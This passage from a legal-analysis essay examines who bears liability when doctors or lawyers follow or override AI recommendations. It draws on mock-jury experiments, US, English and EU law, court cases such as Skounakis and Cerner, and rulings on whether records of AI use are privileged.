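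The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. A second reading may therefore remove most of the added blame for contradicting a correct flag, although the two figures come from separate groups of participants.

The study didn't test why the double reading helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading might look like passive deference to the machine. The deference explanation is odd, because the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the machine's finding. It seems more likely that she looked careless for dismissing a warning after one look. The radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, so either the extra reading or the independent opinion could have made the difference. A third group, in which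 the radiologist read the scan twice but saw the flag before both readings, would have helped separate the two effects.

In a real lawsuit, the radiologist would also have to prove that the first reading took place. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*, which describes an experiment without AI, suggests how much a missing record can matter. Focus groups judged a doctor who hadn't ordered a prostate cancer test. When the doctor's notes didn't mention discussing the test's benefits and risks with the patient, one participant said "Not documented, not done," and 83% thought the care was substandard.

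A record of the first opinion could also be used against the doctor. Suppose the radiologist spots a bleed, the AI calls the scan normal, and she changes her report to match. The file would show that she had been right until she deferred to the software. Neither version of the *Nature Health* case tests this, because the radiologist never changed her mind and the AI was right. Recording a first opinion also takes time, and Everett's trial found somewhat better final decisions when clinicians saw the AI's answer first, so the order that best protects a doctor from blame may not be the best one for her patients.

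### Fear of blame and wrong advice

The radiologists in these cases rejected correct advice. When a doctor rejects wrong advice and the patient does well, there is normally no lawsuit for jurors to hear. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits may therefore conclude that disagreeing with AI is dangerous, even if most of her disagreements are justified. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients suffer as a result, through anxiety and unnecessary tests.

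Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose jurors would find against 30% of doctors who harmed a patient by accepting the AI's advice and 60% of those who did so by rejecting it. The AI recommends a treatment that the doctor thinks would harm 15% of patients like hers, while she prefers one that she thinks would harm 10%. If every harmed patient sued, her risk of losing a case would be 4.5% with the AI's treatment (15% × 30%) and 6% with her own (10% × 60%), so she would be legally safer giving the treatment she believes is worse. If she thought the AI's treatment would harm 30% of such patients, her risk from accepting it would rise to 9%, and her own choice would be safer for both her and the patient.

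With these invented figures, she has a legal incentive to choose the AI's treatment until it is twice as dangerous as the alternative. This supports advice from Alexander Stremitzer, one of Tobia's co-authors, in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. He says doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm. The incentive to follow the AI matters most when the doctor has only mild doubts.

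It is less clear how much this pressure changes what doctors do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with 90 chest X-rays and made-up AI results. They told the radiologists in one session that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. For eight X-rays without cancer that the AI labelled abnormal, radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time when the result would stay on file and 80.5% when it wouldn't. Without AI, they had done so 51.4% of the time.

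The result fits the idea that doctors avoid leaving evidence of a disagreement, but the analysis included only five radiologists. Each judged eight X-rays, so the difference amounts to about two of 40 decisions. When the AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, the radiologists also missed more cancers if its result stayed on file than if it didn't (33.0% against 26.7%), but this could be chance. Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, whether or not it would be kept on file. The effect of a record could be larger in a hospital, where radiologists face real lawsuits.

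Worry about liability can also make doctors avoid AI altogether. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, nearly all the clinicians interviewed agreed that unclear liability made them less willing to rely on AI recommendations, and they feared being blamed for following them. The physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about what would happen when their judgment differed from the AI's.

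### From a written case to a jury

Most of these participants read a short summary alone and answered immediately. Real jurors hear each side's expert witnesses, who might explain why a competent radiologist would dismiss the flag, and then deliberate together. Based on the *Nature Health* percentages, an average jury of twelve would begin with nine members siding with the patient in the single-reading case and six in the double-reading case. Deliberation could widen or close that gap.

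The filmed appendicitis trial came closest to a real courtroom, and the aid had no effect on verdicts. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) reports 655 usable replies, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result. But the aid was a simple scoring system for appendicitis, and jurors may react more strongly to AI. The recent experiments cover only a few cases, mainly in radiology, and a missed bleed on a scan is unusually easy for a layperson to picture. Jurors might be more forgiving of an error involving vague symptoms.

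The experiments also asked only about the doctor, not about others who might be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the organisation that deployed it and the AI system itself. A third gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, participants often moved the blame they had given the AI to the victim and the user. A doctor could therefore receive blame that jurors would rather have assigned to her software. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

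None of these experiments replaces the doctor with a lawyer. The closest is *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, in which participants read about an AI-assisted legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Because what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could step in all changed together across the three versions, the study can't show which of these affected blame. Its participants also weren't judging a lawyer accused of misreading a contract.

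The medical results may not carry over to a lawyer who overrides contract-review software. Mock jurors in the radiology cases know that the patient was bleeding and that the AI was right. If a lawyer rejects the software's reading of "within 30 days of notice" and a court later adopts that reading, jurors would have to decide whether her own reading was reasonable before the ruling. They might be more lenient because the clause was unclear, or harsher because the software had warned her.

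## Liability in medicine for following or overriding the software

To win a negligence case, a patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Duty is seldom in dispute once treatment has begun. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent doctor in the circumstances. A doctor who follows or overrides the software can therefore make the wrong decision without being negligent.

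### Reasonable mistakes and careless ones

In the United States, malpractice law varies by state, and expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. In England, judges decide these cases without a jury. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the two main English precedents. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. One doctor could therefore follow an AI recommendation and another override it, and both could meet the standard.

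Courts also weigh how likely the harm was, how serious it would have been and how much effort it would have taken to prevent. To show how easily doctors overestimate the danger, Berz gives the example of a mammogram test for women of whom 1% have cancer. The test flags 90% of those with cancer and 9% of those without it, so only about 9% of the women it flags have the disease. A doctor who ignored every flag would be right about 91% of the flagged women but would probably still be negligent, because a missed cancer can kill and a second look takes little effort.

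The patient must also prove causation. In England, that means showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose a doctor carelessly dismisses a correct warning about a blood clot and the patient dies, but prompt treatment saves only 40% of such patients. The family would normally lose, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some US states would award part of the damages for the lost chance.

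### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Suppose the woman with chest pain and a recent long flight has a clot in her lungs. The software may identify the clot or wrongly suggest a heart attack, and the doctor may follow or override the software.

| The doctor's response | How the patient could be injured | When the doctor could be in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | The correct treatment causes a complication | She treats carelessly or doesn't explain a serious risk |
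| Rejects right advice | The clot goes untreated | A competent doctor would have acted on the advice or looked into it |
| Follows wrong advice | She gets the wrong treatment, or the right one too late | A competent doctor would have noticed the mistake or checked first |
| Rejects wrong advice | The doctor's own diagnosis is also wrong | She reached that diagnosis carelessly |

If the software suggests a clot and the doctor treats it, the blood-thinning drug may cause bleeding. That is a known risk of the right treatment, so the doctor is in breach only if she made a separate mistake, such as giving the wrong dose.

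If a doctor rejects the software's suggestion of a clot and treats a heart attack instead, the injury is easy to see, but whether she breached her duty depends on her reasons. She had good grounds if she ordered a scan that showed no clot, even if the scan was wrong, but her position is weaker if she never asked about recent travel. Mock jurors tend to be hard on radiologists who contradict a correct AI, but the legal test is whether the decision was reasonable given what was known at the time.

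If a doctor follows wrong advice from the software, Berz thinks official endorsement of the tool would count in the doctor's favour. She would still have to consider the patient's history and any limits in the tool's instructions. If the stakes are high and the software doesn't give a reason she can understand, she may have a duty to run ordinary tests before relying on its answer. If the software wrongly diagnoses a heart attack and those tests also point to one, she has probably acted reasonably.

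Rejecting wrong advice usually helps the patient. But the doctor may replace one mistake with another, for example by rejecting the software's diagnosis of a heart attack and settling on pericarditis when the patient has neither. A lawsuit would then concern how she reached her own diagnosis. If she rejected the software's answer for a foolish reason but happened to be right, the patient would have no injury to sue over.

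### If using the software becomes normal practice

Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), law professor Sara Gerke says US doctors are safest for now if they use AI to confirm their own judgment. This advice helps doctors least when the AI disagrees with them. Gerke expects that following AI will move closer to the standard of care as the software becomes more accurate and common.

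Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to use an accurate tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge when it applies. A doctor who then didn't use the tool would have to explain why. She could point out that the patient refused it, or that its developers hadn't tested it on similar patients, but general unease wouldn't be enough. Courts applying *Bolitho* have already been willing to question doctors who didn't use available diagnostic technology.

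This would affect the four cases differently. Doctors who rejected correct advice would find it harder to defend themselves without a reason specific to the patient, while those who followed wrong advice would find it easier unless the mistake was obvious. Doctors who never looked at the advice, like roughly 30% of those in the first Lahore trial, might be in breach for that alone. The research institute Stanford HAI (2024) similarly warns that courts could eventually see a failure to adopt such tools as harmful.

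Such a duty warrants caution because a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat the specialist treating the patient, and may do worse on patients who were rare in its training data. Berz also excludes generative AI from her analysis. Language models would have difficulty meeting her requirement that doctors can understand why a tool made its recommendation, since a model's written reasons may leave out what drove its answer.

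Normal practice may also include overriding the software. Penda's officers fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts the panel reviewed, so an officer there who made only some of the suggested changes would be doing what most colleagues did. A court could still ask whether those colleagues had a logical basis for doing so.

### A fatal prescription and a delayed order

Case law on these questions is sparse. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including some outside health care. One of the three main types of claim concerned doctors' use of software in decisions about care.

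Two US appeal decisions show how such claims can proceed. Neither involved modern AI, and neither binds later courts. In both, the court decided only that the case could go to trial.

In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey considered a family's claim that a doctor had followed wrong advice. Dr Melissa Sotillo used a weight-loss program from a company called Dr. G's. Following the program, she prescribed the thyroid drug Cytomel to Michelle Skounakis, who already had a prescription for the appetite suppressant phendimetrazine. Skounakis died of a blocked heart artery within 15 days. Her husband sued Sotillo and the company.

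His medical expert, a cardiologist, said that the doctor hadn't taken a full history or done a full examination. The doctor also didn't know that Cytomel's label warned against using it for weight loss, and the patient's body mass index was below the minimum of 30 in the consent form. A lower court excluded the cardiologist's opinions, partly because he wasn't a software expert. The appeal judges said he didn't need to be, since the question was whether the drugs were suitable for the patient.

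The doctor remained in the case despite having followed the program's advice. Following it also linked the advice to the death, which helped keep the company in the case. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, expects courts to hold that a doctor can't delegate medical judgment to a program. He notes that the decision left open how accurate such software has to be.

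In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered software that had changed a doctor's order. At 4:34 p.m. on 5 April 2016, a surgeon in Virginia ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea whose gall bladder she had just removed. She chose "daily" and "once" from two menus. The "once" setting moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, but the order screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

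The correct start time did appear on a later screen, at the bottom of a list of 30 orders. The surgeon would have had to scroll to see it, but the software let her approve the whole list without scrolling. At about 10:30 the next morning, she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage. Both sides agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented it.

The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Taylor's grandmother also sued Cerner, which made the software, and a lower court ruled for Cerner because other people's mistakes might have caused the injury. The appeals court disagreed, two to one. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several legal causes, and Cerner could avoid liability on this ground only by showing that someone else's negligence was the sole cause. The surgeon's approval of the list was therefore not enough to end the case against Cerner.

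### What hospitals and manufacturers answer for

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it buys a tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own, sets it up badly, doesn't train staff or ignores signs that it isn't working. In the Cerner case, the hospital had introduced the 10 a.m. start time to suit its pharmacy. Cerner also blamed it for inadequate training and for nurses who missed a check due at about 9 a.m.

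Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical hospital whose software checks patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reviews 60 factors every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the estimated risk reaches 25%. A patient at 20% gets no alert, and the nurse may stop looking for symptoms because she expects the software to catch them. If the hospital chose 25% without finding out how many septic patients score lower, the patient might have a stronger case against the hospital than against the nurse. A threshold of 10% would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms, so it wouldn't necessarily be safer.

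How a hospital monitors the software also matters. Early in Penda's rollout, warnings did not reliably appear. A hospital that knew of such a problem and did nothing could hardly blame a clinician for missing a warning.

Manufacturers can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn about a danger they knew or should have known about. In 2009, a doctor at another hospital had complained to Cerner that an order had moved to the next day in the same way. The company made the start time a brighter colour at that hospital. The Fourth Circuit held that a jury could treat the complaint as notice of the danger, even though it didn't mention harm to a patient.

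Software that recommends a diagnosis raises a further difficulty with causation. In Cusacovich's simulated consultations, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI even when they couldn't see its suggestion. A manufacturer could use evidence like this to argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake without the software. The patient could answer that argument better if the doctor had recorded the right diagnosis before seeing the software's.

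Because the doctor has the right to override the software, the manufacturer can also argue in its defence that the doctor made the decision. According to Pursuit's *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?*, doctors in Australia can't delegate their duty of care to a computer that only makes recommendations, and a negligence claim against the software company would probably fail because the software wasn't designed to affect the patient directly.

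Similarly, under US drug law, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Weiss asks whether a software company could escape liability for a dangerous recommendation by telling doctors to read the drug's label. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), law professor Brian Sheppard says that software companies seldom face much risk of liability in these cases, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag". He expects AI developers to be even better able to protect themselves. The Cerner decision is some evidence against this, but it concerned a screen that showed the wrong time, which is easier to call a defect than a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

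### When US decision software counts as a device

Since a 2016 change in US law, some decision software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids the device rules, which can require clearance or approval before sale. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
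3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure.

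The FDA recommends satisfying the fourth condition by telling the doctor in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. All of this should be a manageable length, with the most useful details first.

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Its 2022 guidance had said that software giving one specific answer, rather than a list of options, failed the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this was hard to apply because it seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense. The FDA still interprets the law the same way, but says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option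 is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA could later withdraw this promise.

Covington, a law firm, pointed out that the first version didn't explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. The second version partly addresses this with an example in which software may give a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". If software puts the probability of a heart attack at 55%, a clot at 25% and pericarditis at 12%, it should list the alternatives because they are far from improbable. If it puts a heart attack at 94%, developers could argue for or against listing them. For chest pain in an emergency department, the software would probably be a device however many diagnoses it lists, because the decision is urgent.

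A list of diagnoses may not protect doctors from automation bias. The radiologists in Spitzer's study adopted a wrong diagnosis more often when it topped a list than when it appeared alone, though the format may not have caused the difference. The FDA's fourth condition may matter more, but it requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, and a busy doctor may not do so.

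The rule doesn't decide who pays for an injury, but a manufacturer that avoided device regulation by giving doctors enough information can argue in court that the doctor should have read that information.

### EU rules on oversight and defective software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it and "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces. Systems should also enable users to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since even the trained doctors in the first Lahore trial missed many of the planted errors.

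The Act also places duties on organisations that use these systems. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Radiologists with an override button would probably lack real authority if the hospital reprimanded them for slowing down to use it.

Berz explains that medical software counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. She gives August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act's duties, but the EU has since postponed those for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

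The AI Act doesn't itself entitle an injured patient to compensation, although a breach of it may establish fault under national law. In Germany, for example, a patient can claim damages when somebody breaks a law meant to protect people like them. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI but later withdrew it.

The new Product Liability Directive gives patients a more direct way to claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, because even a good tool makes mistakes.

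Suppose a program repeatedly leaves tears in the aorta off its list, and a patient with one dies. The family probably can't see the test results that would reveal the problem. Under the directive, if their evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

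The directive limits a manufacturer's defence that the doctor should have overridden the software. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to the injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the patient in full, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies the software, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, could count as a manufacturer. The directive does not apply in England, which has its own product liability law.

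### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

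There are plausible parallels in medicine. A hospital might buy AI so that each radiologist can report more scans, then blame a radiologist for not checking a result carefully. She would have had the right to override the result, but perhaps not enough time to check it. Similarly, Taylor's surgeon could have scrolled through the details of all 30 orders, and Cerner cited her approval of them as an alternative cause of Taylor's injury.

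The usual reply is that the clinician has information the software lacks. Gorelick, a source in *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*, describes a patient with early sepsis whose borderline vital signs lead an AI tool to suggest sending them home, but who to an experienced emergency doctor may "just not look right". If doctors could avoid liability by agreeing with the software, they would have less reason to examine the patient, which nobody else could do for them.

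This is a good reason to keep some responsibility with the doctor, but it's stronger in some jobs than in others. A doctor at the bedside can ask about the flight and examine the patient's legs. A radiologist who sees only the scan may know little that the software doesn't. Even at the bedside, the software can affect what the doctor looks for. In The Hospitalist's *AI Alerts Versus Clinical Judgment*, a doctor writes that alerts led them to ask why the alert had gone off instead of what might be wrong with the patient.

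The reply also doesn't explain why the doctor should bear all the blame. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach to causation, a court can hold her responsible for failing to examine the patient and the manufacturer responsible for a defect. Hospitals can make the right to override more useful by having a second doctor review serious disagreements with the software, as Berz suggests for areas such as cancer and emergency care. Berz thinks a no-fault compensation scheme might work better than a lawsuit when nobody can tell whose mistake caused the harm.

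### What an override log can prove

A log may show when an alert appeared, whether the doctor opened it, what she did and what reason she gave. Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* advises emergency physicians to record their reasoning, using the patient's notes if the software has no field for it. An unexplained override lets the patient's lawyer suggest that the doctor ignored a safety warning. The defence can reply that prompts are neither mandatory nor the standard of care.

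When a doctor overrides the software, recording a specific reason helps her defence most. A note such as "Clot unlikely, scan clear at 14:10" shows that she considered the software's suggestion and had evidence against it before anybody knew the outcome. It doesn't prove that she was right to rely on the scan, but it gives her expert witness something to defend. A reason chosen from a menu is weaker. If she clicked "will monitor as recommended" and never ordered the blood tests, the log shows that she knew about the risk and didn't do what she said she would.

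The time stamps may also matter. If the doctor dismissed a long warning after two seconds, the patient's lawyer will say that she didn't read it. She may have seen the same warning many times and already ruled out the danger, but her menu choice wouldn't show that. A log of acknowledged alerts could instead make her look more careful than she was, because clicking "acknowledge" doesn't prove that she read the alert.

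Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, suggest that excessive warnings may increase the risk of malpractice claims. A doctor who gets 20 warnings a day for 230 days and overrides 80% of them will have 3,680 recorded overrides a year, and a lawyer needs only one that came before a serious injury. The full log of warnings and overrides could help the defence by showing that most of the warnings were irrelevant, or help the patient by showing that the doctor dismissed nearly all of them. It could also support a claim against a hospital that knew about the excessive warnings and did not change the settings.

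Even a complete log can't establish causation, since it doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered if the doctor had followed the advice. It may not show what the advice was unless the hospital saved the software's output as well as the doctor's response.

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise tests. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court drew no such conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is much shorter than the three years English patients usually have to sue. If an EU hospital deletes its logs after six months and a patient sues two years later, the hospital may not have broken any rule in the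 Act, but it can no longer use the logs to show why its doctor overrode the software.

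## Liability in contract review for the reading chosen

A lawyer who misreads a clause is liable only if the mistake causes her client a loss, which usually happens when the other party insists on a different reading. A claim over a misread clause therefore tends to involve two disputes, one between the parties over what the clause means and one between the client and the lawyer over how she dealt with it.

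Suppose a buyer's lawyer runs the buyer's standard supply contract through a review tool. The tool flags delivery "within 30 days of notice" because "days" could mean calendar days or business days. She decides it means calendar days from posting, clears the flag, leaves the wording unchanged and tells the buyer nothing. The buyer posts its notice on 1 June 2026, records 1 July as the delivery deadline and cancels on 6 July because nothing has arrived. The goods arrive on 8 July. The buyer refuses them, and the seller claims the $40,000 it lost by reselling them at a lower price.

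If the contract lets the buyer cancel for late delivery, the buyer wins on either calendar-day reading (1 or 4 July) and loses on either business-day reading (13 or 16 July).

### How courts read an unclear clause

In the United States, a clause is ambiguous if a reasonable person could read it in more than one way. A disagreement between the parties isn't enough, and the judge decides whether the clause is ambiguous. New York judges generally look only at the contract itself. California judges first consider outside evidence provisionally, to see whether the words could have the meaning one party claims. Once a judge finds an ambiguity, emails and earlier drafts can help resolve it, and a jury may have to decide which witnesses to believe.

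The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, sets separate rules for sales of goods. Courts applying it can consider trade customs and the parties' earlier dealings without first finding an ambiguity. If the seller had filled ten earlier orders on a business-day count and the buyer had never complained, that would be strong evidence that the parties meant business days.

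If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, a court may prefer the reading less favourable to the party who supplied the wording, as Justice Prosser did in *Walters*. The buyer supplied the wording here, so this rule favours the seller. But many courts use it only as a last resort, and it has less force if both sides' lawyers worked on the wording. "Days" ordinarily includes weekends, so the buyer has a fair chance of winning before a court reaches this rule.

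Section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, deals with parties who signed the same words with different meanings in mind. If the buyer knew the seller meant business days, and the seller didn't know the buyer meant anything else, the clause means business days. The result is the same if the buyer had reason to know the seller's meaning and the seller had no reason to know the buyer's. If neither party was more at fault than the other, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and there may be no contract, as in the case of the two ships called Peerless.

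English courts ask what the words would have meant to a reasonable person with the background knowledge that both parties had when they signed. They can use that background even if the clause looks clear. But they generally can't use the parties' negotiations to decide what a clause means, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). If the seller mentioned "30 working days" in an email before signing, the email might therefore decide a US case but not help to interpret the clause in England. It could still support a claim for rectification, in which a court corrects a document, sometimes because one party knowingly took advantage of the other's mistake.

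The rule against the drafter also has only a small role in English commercial contracts between parties of similar bargaining power. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer contract has more than one possible meaning, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails.

### What the client must prove against the lawyer

Suppose a court chooses the business-days reading, and the buyer pays the seller $40,000 and then sues its own lawyer. Like a patient suing a doctor, the buyer has to prove that the lawyer breached a duty and that the breach caused its loss.

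The lawyer can argue that calendar days was a reasonable reading. Many US courts don't hold lawyers liable for a reasonable judgment on an unsettled question, and the judges in *Walters* disagreed about how to count 30 days. The buyer's better complaint is that the lawyer saw two meanings and told nobody. In *Barker v Baxendale Walker* (2017), England's Court of Appeal accepted that a solicitor can interpret a provision correctly, or at least reasonably, and still be negligent for not warning the client that a court might disagree. That duty depended on how significant the risk was. The case concerned tax legislation, so applying its reasoning to a delivery clause is an inference, though a modest one.

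The buyer must then show what would have happened if the lawyer had done her job. She might have proposed clearer wording, in which case the buyer would have to prove that it would have wanted the change, that the seller would have accepted it, and that the new wording would have prevented the loss. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), California's supreme court confirmed that clients who sue over a badly negotiated deal must show that they would have done better without the lawyer's mistake.

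Almost any clear wording would have prevented this loss. The buyer would have been entitled to cancel under "30 calendar days", while under "30 business days" it would have known to wait and the goods would have arrived in time. But if the buyer's complaint was that its factory stood idle in the first week of July, only the calendar-day wording would have helped, and the seller might have refused it or raised the price.

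Another possibility is that the lawyer would have warned the buyer. If the buyer had known that the deadline might be as late as 16 July, it could have waited ten more days before cancelling. This argument doesn't depend on the seller's agreement, so it may be easier to prove. But any client can say afterwards that it would have been careful, so the claim would be more convincing if the buyer had a record of waiting out doubtful deadlines on other contracts.

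English law treats the seller's likely response differently. Since *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client has had to prove on the balance of probabilities what it would have done itself, but it need only show a real and substantial chance that a third party, such as the seller, would have cooperated. The court then reduces the damages to match that chance. The table applies both approaches to a claim that depends on a redraft, with a loss of 40,000 in either currency.

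| Chance that the seller would have agreed | Damages if the client must prove it was more likely than not | Damages for the lost chance in England |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 12,000 |
| 60% | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| 90% | 40,000 | 36,000 |

This is roughly the reverse of the position in medicine, where some US states compensate patients for a lost chance and England normally doesn't.

### What the stored flag could prove

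Lawyers will find it harder to say they overlooked an ambiguity if a stored record shows that the AI flagged it. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that US courts generally treat prompts, outputs and logs like any other electronic records, so a party may have to preserve them and hand them over. A user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for this purpose, even if the software company stores it. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026), parties have already quoted companies' AI chats in court as direct evidence of knowledge and intent.

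In the buyer's claim against its lawyer, the flag would be useful evidence that she knew about the two meanings, especially if the log shows that she opened it and typed a reason for dismissing it. It would be weaker evidence if she had cleared forty flags at once, or if the tool flagged nearly everything, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the CLAUSE benchmark, because a competent lawyer might reasonably ignore such a tool. A label such as "minor issue" might mean only that the clause departed from the playbook. The flag would not help show whether the seller would have accepted a redraft.

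The flag is of limited use in the dispute between buyer and seller, because section 201 depends on what the buyer knew about the seller's meaning. A court would normally treat the lawyer's knowledge as the buyer's, but the flag shows only that the words could mean business days, not that this seller took them that way. Together with the email about working days, it would make a strong case. By itself, it might support an argument that the buyer had reason to know the seller's meaning, but that is an inference from the wording of section 201, not an established use of it. The same argument could hurt a seller whose own software had flagged the clause.

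### Whether records of AI use are privileged

The buyer may try to keep the flag from the seller by claiming privilege. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. (Neither is much of an obstacle when the buyer sues its own lawyer, because the privilege belongs to the buyer.)

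In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was a target of the investigation, and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff held that the documents weren't privileged because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, and Heppner hadn't used Claude on his lawyers' instructions. He called the last point a closer call, and said that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. He also denied work-product protection, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and their strategy at the time wasn't reflected in them.

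Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a plaintiff without a lawyer had not lost work-product protection by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*). A Colorado court took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026, although Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* points out that the plaintiff's prompts weren't directly at issue. In June, the Texas Business Court mostly protected a party's ChatGPT conversations but ordered some disclosure, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, a firm that acted in the case.

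These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* explains that the federal rule for civil cases protects material a party prepares without a lawyer. In criminal cases, by contrast, courts have focused on protecting lawyers' own thinking. Gunderson Dettmer adds that most of the rulings that granted protection involved people representing themselves or a state rule that expressly covers a party's own material.

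None of them concerned a lawyer reviewing a draft contract. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of non-public tools among the questions that *Heppner* left open. Work-product protection probably wouldn't cover the flag on the delivery clause, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the tool produced it. Attorney-client privilege might cover it if the lawyer used a confidential system to prepare advice for the buyer and the record reveals what the buyer told her. If the buyer's contract manager had pasted the draft into a public chatbot on his own initiative, *Heppner* suggests that the seller could obtain the exchange.

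### Professional duties

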